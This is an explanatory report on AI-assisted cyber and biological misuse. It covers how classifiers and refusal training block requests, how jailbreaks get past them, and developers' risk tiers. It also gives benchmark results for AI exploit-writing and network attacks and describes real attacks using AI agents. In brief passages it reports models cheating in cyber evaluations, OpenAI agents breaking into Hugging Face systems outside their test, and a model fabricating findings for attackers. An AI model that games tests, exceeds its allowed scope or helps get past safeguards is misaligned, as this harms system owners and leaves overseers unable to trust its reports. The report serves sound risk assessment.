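# AI-assisted cyber and biological misuse, and what classifier safeguards can and cannot block

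## What do uplift, jailbreak and classifier mean?

AI-assisted cyber and biological misuse means using AI models to break into computer systems or develop biological weapons. The companies that build the most capable models try to prevent it with safeguards, which are any measures that reduce misuse, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or closing an offender's account. One safeguard is the classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that scores a request or an answer for danger and can block it. Classifiers became more important in 2026. In April, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a new class of model only to selected defenders of computer systems. It delayed the general release until June, when it had new classifiers to put around the model.

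### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train it in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists public internet material, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and certain rules. Most of a model's knowledge of software or viruses comes from pretraining, and post-training mainly shapes how it uses that knowledge.

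An agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps. Someone connects the model to a tool such as a web browser or a computer's command line. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model uses that result to decide on the next command. This loop can go on for hours. The payments company Stripe, an early customer for Fable 5, told Anthropic that the model had carried out a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. An agent can itself carry out steps that a chatbot could only advise a person to take, and this matters much more for hacking than for biology.

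### Uplift and dual use

Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from an AI model beyond what other available tools would give. For example, someone fixing a dripping tap gets no uplift from a model that repeats the first page of search results. If the model instead identifies the worn part from a photograph and explains why yesterday's repair failed, it gives a beginner a lot of uplift but a plumber almost none. Any claim about uplift therefore has to specify who is using the model and what they could have used instead.

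Developers use different baselines. Anthropic gives internet search engines as an example. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on its most dangerous model capabilities, compares the model's help with unlimited access to the tools that existed in 2021, before ChatGPT. If the baseline instead moved forward every year, a new model might look harmless merely because last year's models already gave the same help.

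Measuring uplift depends partly on judgement. Anthropic has specialists test a model on biological and chemical weapons scenarios and rate its uplift from 0 to 4. A 0 means the model offers nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. A 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields, a 3 means it is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it offers insights that few experts anywhere could. The same specialists separately rate the feasibility of the resulting plan from 0 to 3. A model can score high on uplift and low on feasibility, because it may be very helpful on some parts of a plan that still fails on others.

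Much of this knowledge is dual use, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Engineers who want to repair a flaw in a program and intruders who want to exploit it both have to find it first. In biology, Anthropic gives the example of designing the harmless viruses that carry gene therapies into cells, a skill that could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Because a legitimate user and a malicious one may type exactly the same request, some developers run trusted access programmes, which give vetted users a model with some of its safeguards lifted. Anthropic, for example, sells the same underlying model as Fable, the public version with blocking safeguards, and as Mythos, which has some of those safeguards relaxed.

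### Refusal training and classifiers

The older way to stop a model from giving dangerous help is to train it to refuse. During post-training, the developer rewards the model for turning down requests such as how to produce chemical weapons. The model learns to refuse without a separate system monitoring it. But the same network holds the dangerous knowledge and determines whether the model shares it, so a prompt that changes how the network interprets a request can also remove the refusal.

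A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce output that its safeguards should have blocked. Refusal training alone has been a weak defense against jailbreaks in the past. In a test described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers refused 14% of the 10,000 jailbreak prompts that researchers had generated. Training has improved since then. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies used different prompts and covered different subjects, so their figures don't form a single trend. Even at a 91.5% refusal rate, about one attempt in twelve gets through, and an attacker can usually try more than once.

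A jailbreak is more useful to an attacker if it works on many questions, because building a weapon or carrying out an intrusion raises a long series of them. Researchers therefore pay most attention to universal jailbreaks, each of which works across most harmful requests in a domain. Each study sets its own cut-off for what counts as universal. In its first public contest, Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions on a list. A later demonstration used eight questions.

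A classifier is a system separate from the main model that only scores text for danger. Developers train it on examples of allowed and forbidden content. In Anthropic's example, recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. An attacker has to get a useful answer out of the main model and also get that answer past the classifier, and a trick that works on one may well fail on the other. Because the two are separate, a developer can also retrain the classifier after a new attack without changing the main model, or switch it off for some users. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters and differ only in the safeguards around them.

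An input classifier reads the user's request, so it can stop an exchange before the main model starts answering. It has trouble with requests that look innocent but lead to a dangerous answer. An output classifier reads the answer, where the dangerous content would appear, but an answer can be hard to interpret without the request. For example, "Keep it at 80 degrees and stir until it thickens" is harmless if "it" is custard, but might not be if "it" is something else. Some newer systems therefore use an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together.

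A probe is a classifier that reads the main model's internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it works, instead of text. It takes very little compute to run. For cyber requests to Fable 5.1, Anthropic runs a probe on all traffic and passes whatever it flags to a larger classifier, which helps determine whether to block the conversation.

On most interfaces, when the classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.1, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This is called fallback. It makes a false positive, which is a harmless exchange that a classifier blocks, less disruptive for an honest user.

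Developers use refusal training and classifiers together. OpenAI describes its safeguards as trained refusals, system-wide classifiers, and detection that continues after the conversation ends. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise distinguishes between model training, safeguards that act while the model is running, and later monitoring and account enforcement.

### Why cyber and biology appear together

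Cyber and biological misuse require very different skills, but they are discussed together because developers single out both as areas where a model could contribute to harm on a very large scale. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of that industry body has published a safety framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. OpenAI follows a capability most closely when it meets five conditions: the capability could plausibly lead to severe harm, it can be measured, the threat is severe, people could not already cause the harm with existing tools, and the harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judges that biology (together with chemistry) and cybersecurity both meet these conditions.

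The definition of "severe" harm varies. In the Preparedness Framework, it means thousands of people dying or suffering grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. Ordinary fraud and minor hacking can still cause harm, but they fall well below both thresholds.

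Cyber and biological misuse differ mainly in how much of the work a model can do itself. A cyberattack takes place on computers, so an agent with network access and the right tools can look for flaws, write code to exploit them and run it. Biological work needs materials, equipment and people to do the physical work. Anthropic describes the processes behind biological weapons as demanding in both knowledge and skill, prone to failure and full of bottlenecks. A model can explain a step or help find out why it went wrong, but someone still has to carry it out in a laboratory. Automated laboratories could reduce this difference, and OpenAI's highest biological risk level already covers a model connected to equipment that completes the process without people.

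The difference also affects testing. A developer can run a model against a sealed-off copy of real software and count how many attacks succeed. Nobody can responsibly test a biological weapon that way, so the evidence comes from indirect measures such as exam questions, design tasks and experts' ratings. The difference affects classifiers too, because the danger in biology is mostly information, which may fit in a single answer, while in cyber it may be a long run of actions. Anthropic weighted the training data for its cyber classifiers towards longer agent tasks because those make widespread abuse possible.

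Criminals can make money from cyberattacks, so Anthropic expects determined efforts to get around its cyber safeguards. Far fewer people want to carry out biological attacks, but the worst case is more severe. OpenAI writes that millions of people could die if the ability to create new biological agents of the most dangerous class spread.

### The developers' risk levels

Each large developer publishes capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before it needed extra scrutiny or stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic, a California law now requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic uses two levels for cyber and two for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's newer governance framework has three tiers, and Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the High and Critical levels in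 its Preparedness Framework.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, lower | **Tier 1:** meaningful technical help for active operations that use known attack methods; large operations still depend on people | **Tier 1:** help no better than public sources, or material technical help with known methods. **Tier 2 (High):** removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets |
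| Cyber, upper | **Tier 2:** complete, autonomous operations, with novel offensive capability and the ability to adapt and persist | **Tier 3 (Critical):** finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal |
| Chemical and biological, lower | **CB-1:** significant help for people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential | **Tier 2 (High):** meaningful help for novices to create a known threat |
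| Chemical and biological, upper | **CB-2:** a working substitute for the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon | **Tier 3 (Critical):** enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the full engineering cycle through connected equipment |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological levels are fairly similar. "Basic training" means something like an undergraduate science degree for Anthropic and a basic relevant technical background for OpenAI, and in both schemes the higher level concerns new weapons instead of known ones. The cyber levels don't match, which can cause confusion because both companies use the word "tier". A model that automated the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws would reach OpenAI's Tier 2, but it could remain in Anthropic's Tier 1 as long as large operations still needed people. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic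 placed Mythos 5.1 in its lower cyber tier and OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical, but readers can't tell from those labels alone how far apart the two models are.

OpenAI's labels may also change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework in August 2026.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the smallest set of abilities it would need for each. These abilities define a Critical Capability Level, a point at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The framework includes such levels for cyber and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In April 2026, Google DeepMind introduced another kind of level, the Tracked Capability Level, in certain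 domains, according to a later addition to its announcement of the framework (Google DeepMind, 2025).

Developers often assign a model's level as a precaution, without establishing that the model has reached it. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has passed CB-1, and it treats its recent models as though they had. OpenAI has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. The levels also describe what a model can do with its safeguards off, which may be very different from what the public can get it to do. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like the older Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because the classifiers flag those tasks and Opus 4.8 answers them instead.

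## How much can AI models do in a cyber operation?

A cyber operation is a series of different tasks. The attacker studies the target, finds a flaw in its software, writes an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw), spreads from the first computer to others, and steals or damages something. In controlled tests during 2026, the strongest AI models did most of these tasks with little or no human help, and several completed a whole simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. There is much less evidence about how they perform against well-defended organisations.

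### How a model amplifies an operation

A model can replace some expensive skilled labour. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take it over. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one long attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. These prices cover one attempt, whether or not it succeeds, and on average none of the four models got past the halfway point.

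Models also work fast and without breaks. In ExploitGym, a public test, models try to turn each of 869 real flaws into a working exploit. Anthropic gave its models two or six hours per flaw, and Mythos 5.1 produced more exploits than its predecessor, Mythos 5.

An attacker can run many copies of a model at once. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one success. When the attacker is looking for flaws in a copy of some software on their own computer, failed attempts cost only money. Against a live network, each failure might alert the defenders, so extra attempts are worth less.

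Models also succeed far more often when they can work for longer. Researchers measure this work in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, success on cyber tasks rose steadily as the token limit rose. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more, and no model finished the simulated company network with a limit below 30 million. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. AISI found that extra tokens helped most where agents could check their own work, which is often possible in hacking because an exploit either works or fails.

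Finally, a model may let less skilled people do work that used to require an expert. AISI sorts its short cyber tasks into four levels, from tasks that suit a technical person with little security experience to expert tasks, which typically require ten or more years in the field. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that a year later this model, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders, succeeded on 73% of expert-level attempts. This is only indirect evidence of what beginners could do with a model, because AISI's specialists set up the tools and told the model what to do.

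### Turning known flaws into exploits

ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into a working exploit. It covers 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript in web pages. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw. Automatic checks award up to 16 marks in five tiers. The lowest tiers cover reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, and the highest requires the model to run arbitrary code on the target. The checks repeat each exploit under varying conditions, so a model can't pass with a value that happened to work once.

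Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 ten times on each flaw, for a total of 410 runs. In five of the runs on each flaw, the model made a single uninterrupted attempt. In the other five, software prompted it to keep trying whenever it stopped before reaching a full exploit. Mythos 5.1 reached a full exploit in 222 runs, or 54%. The reminders raised its average score slightly, from 11.80 marks to 12.61.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Astra a score of 100% on the same test. This isn't directly comparable with Mythos 5.1's 54%, because OpenAI gave full credit for a flaw if any one of five attempts produced a full exploit, whereas Anthropic's figure is a share of all attempts. OpenAI also suspects that Astra's score is too high, because the model may have learned about old V8 flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different flaw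 from the following year and used that one to take control.

To reduce this problem, OpenAI assembled a test of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra produced full exploits much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. It also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its exploits. This smaller test is better evidence of skill than the perfect score, because Astra couldn't have memorised the answers.

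Another test, SRE-Bench, avoids memorisation by using 19 privately developed programs. It measures reverse engineering, or working out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 99.2% of the 262 tasks when given four attempts at each, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic and Mozilla, Firefox's developer, built a similar exploit test from crashes in Firefox 147, an old version of the browser whose flaws Mozilla has since fixed. Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 245 of 250 trials. But the test ran Firefox's JavaScript engine by itself, without the sandbox that normally keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would also need to get past the sandbox.

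### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test requires a model to find a flaw itself instead of starting from a known one. The test covers about 830 entry points in 228 open-source projects where testers already knew that certain inputs caused a crash. The model receives a fully patched version of the software and no hint about where a flaw might be. It scores 0.2 for a crash that shows a memory error, more for gaining some control over the program's memory, and 1.0 for taking over what the program does next.

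| Model | OSS-Fuzz: trials in which it found a flaw | OSS-Fuzz: top grades | Firefox 147: full exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 52.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 | 88.4% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 | 98.0% |

The three models are about equally good at finding flaws, but they differ greatly at exploiting them. This suggests that the two abilities can develop separately and that recent progress has been mostly in exploitation. The Firefox results follow the same pattern. Opus 5 gained at least partial control in 87.2% of trials, close to Mythos 5's 90.0%, but it turned far fewer of those trials into full exploits.

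Models may still be improving at finding flaws, even though the rate at which they find them is flat. Any qualifying crash counts as a find, so a model that found deeper or more dangerous flaws would score no higher. The remaining fifth of trials may also be unusually difficult. The number of top grades more than quadrupled, from 4 to 17, but 17 is only about 2% of the targets. Mythos 5.1 rarely got from an unguided search to full control, though it almost always succeeded when Anthropic gave it a Firefox crash to start from.

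Whether a model can exploit flaws or only find them matters for deciding what to block. A maintainer can often fix a crash without a working exploit, but an intruder needs one. A model that only finds flaws may therefore help defenders more than attackers, though it still saves an intruder who knows how to exploit flaws a lot of searching.

Developers can't avoid these abilities just by leaving hacking out of the training. Anthropic says Opus 5 is a general-purpose model with no specific training for cyber tasks. It still did better on these tests than the older Opus 4.8, and Anthropic believes its cyber skill probably comes from general improvement.

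### Unknown flaws in well-protected products

Finding a new flaw in a product whose makers have added layers of protection is much harder than exploiting a published flaw. OpenAI tested Astra on this harder task, using a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. OpenAI's experts supervised the runs for safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra received the source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents.

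Astra broke out of the browser's sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this version lacked some of the released version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the released version, which took another 12 hours. Astra took less than 12 hours to find new flaws in the operating system and build an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. An attacker would already need some access to the machine to use this exploit.

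The security company Irregular tested Astra separately, and OpenAI published the results. On a set of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One flaw let someone without a login read and change any data in a widely used database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

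OpenAI's and Irregular's findings are hard to reconcile. They may differ partly because Irregular ran its tests without public internet access, while OpenAI gave Astra web access. The two may also have meant different things by "hardened". One of the two routes to OpenAI's Critical level requires such exploits in "many" hardened systems. The published cases show that Astra could produce them for at least one major browser and one operating system, but they are weaker evidence that it could do so for "many" systems.

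Astra clearly outperforms its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An OpenAI test used 22 challenges based on kinds of software that OpenAI's internal systems use, mostly programs that read files. Astra succeeded on 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. All but one of the flaws involved were previously unknown. Irregular estimated that each solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token.

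### Attacking a whole network

An exploit is only one part of an attack. AISI tests the rest on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, is the company network mentioned above. It has about 20 machines in four sections, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. The attacker starts with a foothold inside the network and has to keep planning and acting until it controls all of it.

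Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. In AISI's original test, it completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary computers, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

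AISI later received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A model can thus become considerably more capable without a change of name, so a test of an early version may soon be out of date. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

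More computing power helped on these ranges as well. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each doubling of the computing power the models used added roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no point at which adding more stopped helping.

By July 2026, four closed-weight models (whose developers keep the parameters private) had finished The Last Ones, and the best two did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. That month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in 10 attempts and reached step 17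 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models.

Kimi K3 was further behind at writing exploits. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of 24% for GLM-5.2, but it didn't produce a full exploit for any of the 41 flaws. The strongest models produced full exploits for about 20 on average. Taking over a small network with planted weaknesses probably doesn't require the sort of exploit needed against a modern browser engine, which may explain how Kimi K3 could take over the network without completing any browser exploits.

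Even a one-in-ten success rate matters for a model that people can download, because they can rerun it as often as they can pay for the computing. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They call the assessment preliminary. Moonshot AI's hosting of the model limited which tests they could run, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone.

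Kimi K3 trails the leading models, but open-weight models have been catching up. Before Kimi K3, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warns that this trend doesn't predict how soon an open-weight model will match the large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

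### How fast the abilities are growing

To track progress over time, AISI estimates a time horizon for each model, which is the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Its researchers estimate how long a human expert would take on each of their short cyber tasks, then fit a curve relating the model's success rate to that time. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, measured in the expert's working time rather than the model's.

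In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over a year, the first rate would multiply the horizon by about 2.8 and the second by almost 6. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both trends. AISI doesn't know whether they were a single jump or the beginning of a faster trend.

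The estimated doubling time doesn't depend heavily on any one model, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when each of the earlier models was left out in turn. The tasks are a bigger source of doubt. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of them and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so they can't show how much further its ability extends.

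The token limit makes even more difference. When AISI raised it from 2.5 million to 50 million, the estimated horizon of the leading models went from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI had said its longest task was 12 hours long, so the 14-hour figure seems to be an extrapolation. The higher limit also made the growth trend roughly 60% steeper for models released over the past year. But newer models did worse than older ones on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

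Other groups have found similar rates. From results published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering tasks since late 2024. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts and found that offensive cyber ability had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus measures its horizon at a 50% success rate and AISI uses 80%, so their figures in hours are not comparable. On Lyptus's measure, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take an expert about three hours.

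### What the tests leave out

Anthropic switched off the safeguards for its capability tests, and AISI and CAISI did the same for the American models they compared with Kimi K3. This is the right way to find out what a model can do, but the public uses these models with safeguards on. Fable 5.1's classifiers, for instance, keep it at about the level of an older model on cyber tasks. The difference between the tested model and the public one is small for Kimi K3, because its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards.

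The simulated networks are easier to attack than most real ones. AISI notes that they have no active defenders and few of the usual security tools, and that a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers also built in a route to the goal, and the model starts with access to the network. An intruder at a real company would first have to get in, and a single mistake that alerted defenders could end the attack.

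There is some evidence that staying hidden is harder for models than breaking in. In OpenAI's account of Irregular's smaller challenges, Astra averaged 100% on finding and exploiting flaws and 100% on simulated network attacks, but only 52% on evasion. There were only 22 challenges in total, so this result is suggestive at most.

AISI has also tried models on a defended system, a test copy of its own cloud research platform. Over two weeks, its staff used several of the leading models to look for mistakes in the platform's settings. They found several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Because the staff worked with the models and knew the platform well, the exercise is better evidence of what defenders can achieve than of what an outsider could. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents also showed ability against systems outside the test they were taking,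 ExploitGym, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Tight token limits in tests make models look weaker than they are, and cheating can make them look stronger. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Some graders are also less independent than they should be. On ExploitGym, a model sometimes exploits a different flaw from the intended one, so an AI judge reviews each success. In Anthropic's runs, the judge was the same model that was being tested.

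All of these tests measure a model working alone or under light supervision, not uplift. Measuring uplift would require a controlled trial in which similar people attempt the same attack, some with the model and some with only their usual tools.

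## How have attackers used AI so far?

Criminals and government hackers have used AI agents in real attacks since at least 2025, and the UK's cyber agency reported a marked rise in such attacks in autumn 2026. The agents have mostly made familiar kinds of attack faster, cheaper and easier to run against many targets at once. It is much harder to tell how many of the attacks would have failed without AI.

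None of the accounts below comes from a controlled trial, which would be the best evidence. The next best comes from AI companies, which can see what an attacker asked a model to do and how the model responded. Investigators who find traces of an AI tool on a victim's network can show that the attacker used AI, but not what the attacker would have achieved without it. A rise in the number of attacks is even weaker evidence, because it can have many other causes.

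### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins.

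Human operators chose the targets. Copies of Claude studied the targets' systems, found flaws, wrote exploits, moved through the networks and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators stepped in at a few points, such as to approve an exploit or decide which data to take. In one sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. At its busiest, the system carried out several operations per second, which no human team could do by hand.

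The model's mistakes also hindered the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported some login details that didn't work and presented some public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, found it hard to believe that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else. Other critics compared AI to the hacking toolkits that attackers have used for decades, which are useful but haven't made attacks much more severe. Anthropic's report contains no network addresses or file signatures from the attack, so outsiders couldn't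 check it against their own records.

Even if the 80–90% figure is right, it measures how much of the work the model did, not uplift, which is how much the model added to what the attackers could already do. Ordinary scanning software also sends thousands of requests without supervision. The group was well resourced and relied mostly on standard open-source tools, so it might have broken into the same organisations without AI, though probably with more people or more time. Anthropic's account is strong evidence that a model can carry out most of a real operation, but it only weakly supports the claim that the break-ins depended on the model.

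### Spies and extortionists in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was an espionage campaign whose methods and targets fit a Russian state group. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole hundreds of gigabytes of data, including the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. AI agents reworked the group's malware whenever security products began to detect it. Attackers normally have to spend time and money when their malware is detected, so this automation could make detection less useful to defenders.

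Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. One broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. In another case, an attacker went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

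Anthropic says that individuals in these cases attacked several victims in campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This is the most direct claim of uplift in the record, and Anthropic could see how the attackers used its models, but the claim is still a judgement about what would have happened without AI. One of the criminals left a server address and several passwords exposed, which suggests carelessness but doesn't show how well that person could have hacked without Claude. CyberScoop summarised the report as showing that AI had removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals. The cases show that both groups got substantial help from AI, but not that they are now equally capable.

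Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show what typical misuse looks like. A separate analysis by Anthropic covers a broader sample, the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in how they coordinate AI agents, rather than in their technical skill. The sample still leaves out anyone Anthropic didn't catch and everyone who used another company's models.

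### The attacks of autumn 2026

Many of the attacks in autumn 2026 involved ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI models to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Security teams use such tools for authorised tests. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), attackers adopted ARTEX within weeks of its release in July. Its code disappeared from GitHub, the site that hosted it, on 8 October, but copies kept spreading. By late November, a count had found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some of these panels are run by researchers and authorised testers rather than attackers.

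Microsoft found that a group aligned with the Chinese state used ARTEX in an attack that reached customers of ConnectWise, a software company. The group's agents tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations. In several of the attacks, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the organisation. The security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to another China-based group, which targeted more than 200 organisations in October and planted malware at nine of them.

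These cases are strong evidence that attackers used AI, because investigators identified the tool, but only moderate evidence that it made a difference. Attackers have long used ordinary scripts to try passwords on thousands of accounts, so a large number of targets is weak evidence by itself. The attackers' speed after breaking in is stronger evidence, because they have to work out how an unfamiliar system is organized. CrowdStrike's figures also suggest that most attempts have limited success, since the attackers planted malware at fewer than 5% of their targets. That may still be worthwhile if each additional target takes very little extra effort.

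The European Commission, the EU's executive body, noticed the first signs of an attack on 22 October. Its spokesman called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but didn't name the tool. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the EU's cyber response team had identified the tool as ARTEX. The attack reportedly disrupted staff services such as payroll and medical reimbursements for more than ten days. Some of this disruption may have come from the Commission's response, because it took several applications offline as a precaution (Cameron, 2026, *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*). Investigators found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly.

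The Commission had disclosed two other breaches that year, in January and March. Both happened before ARTEX came out, so attackers evidently didn't need it to get into some of the Commission's systems. The October attack shows that AI-assisted attacks can reach a major institution, but the public evidence doesn't show whether a conventional attack would have done less damage.

### Official warnings

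On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps British organisations defend their computers, published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). It had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with organisations in several sectors reporting incidents. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) quotes the agency's finding that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The AI tools did nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already do.

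Yet the NCSC also described the tools as "an uplift in capability". It found that they work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from failed attempts and cost little to run. Human attackers can often make the same checks, but not at that speed and scale. An agent may find in minutes a forgotten access key that would otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

The tools' activity is easy to detect, which is a disadvantage for attackers. This fits the laboratory finding that Astra did much worse at evading detection than at breaking in. The NCSC warns that future tools may be harder to detect.

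The NCSC's notice is good evidence that AI-assisted attacks have become more common, because it draws on real incidents and the agency has no product to sell. But it gives no count, so the size of the increase is unknown. Some of the apparent increase could reflect better detection, since defenders now know what to look for.

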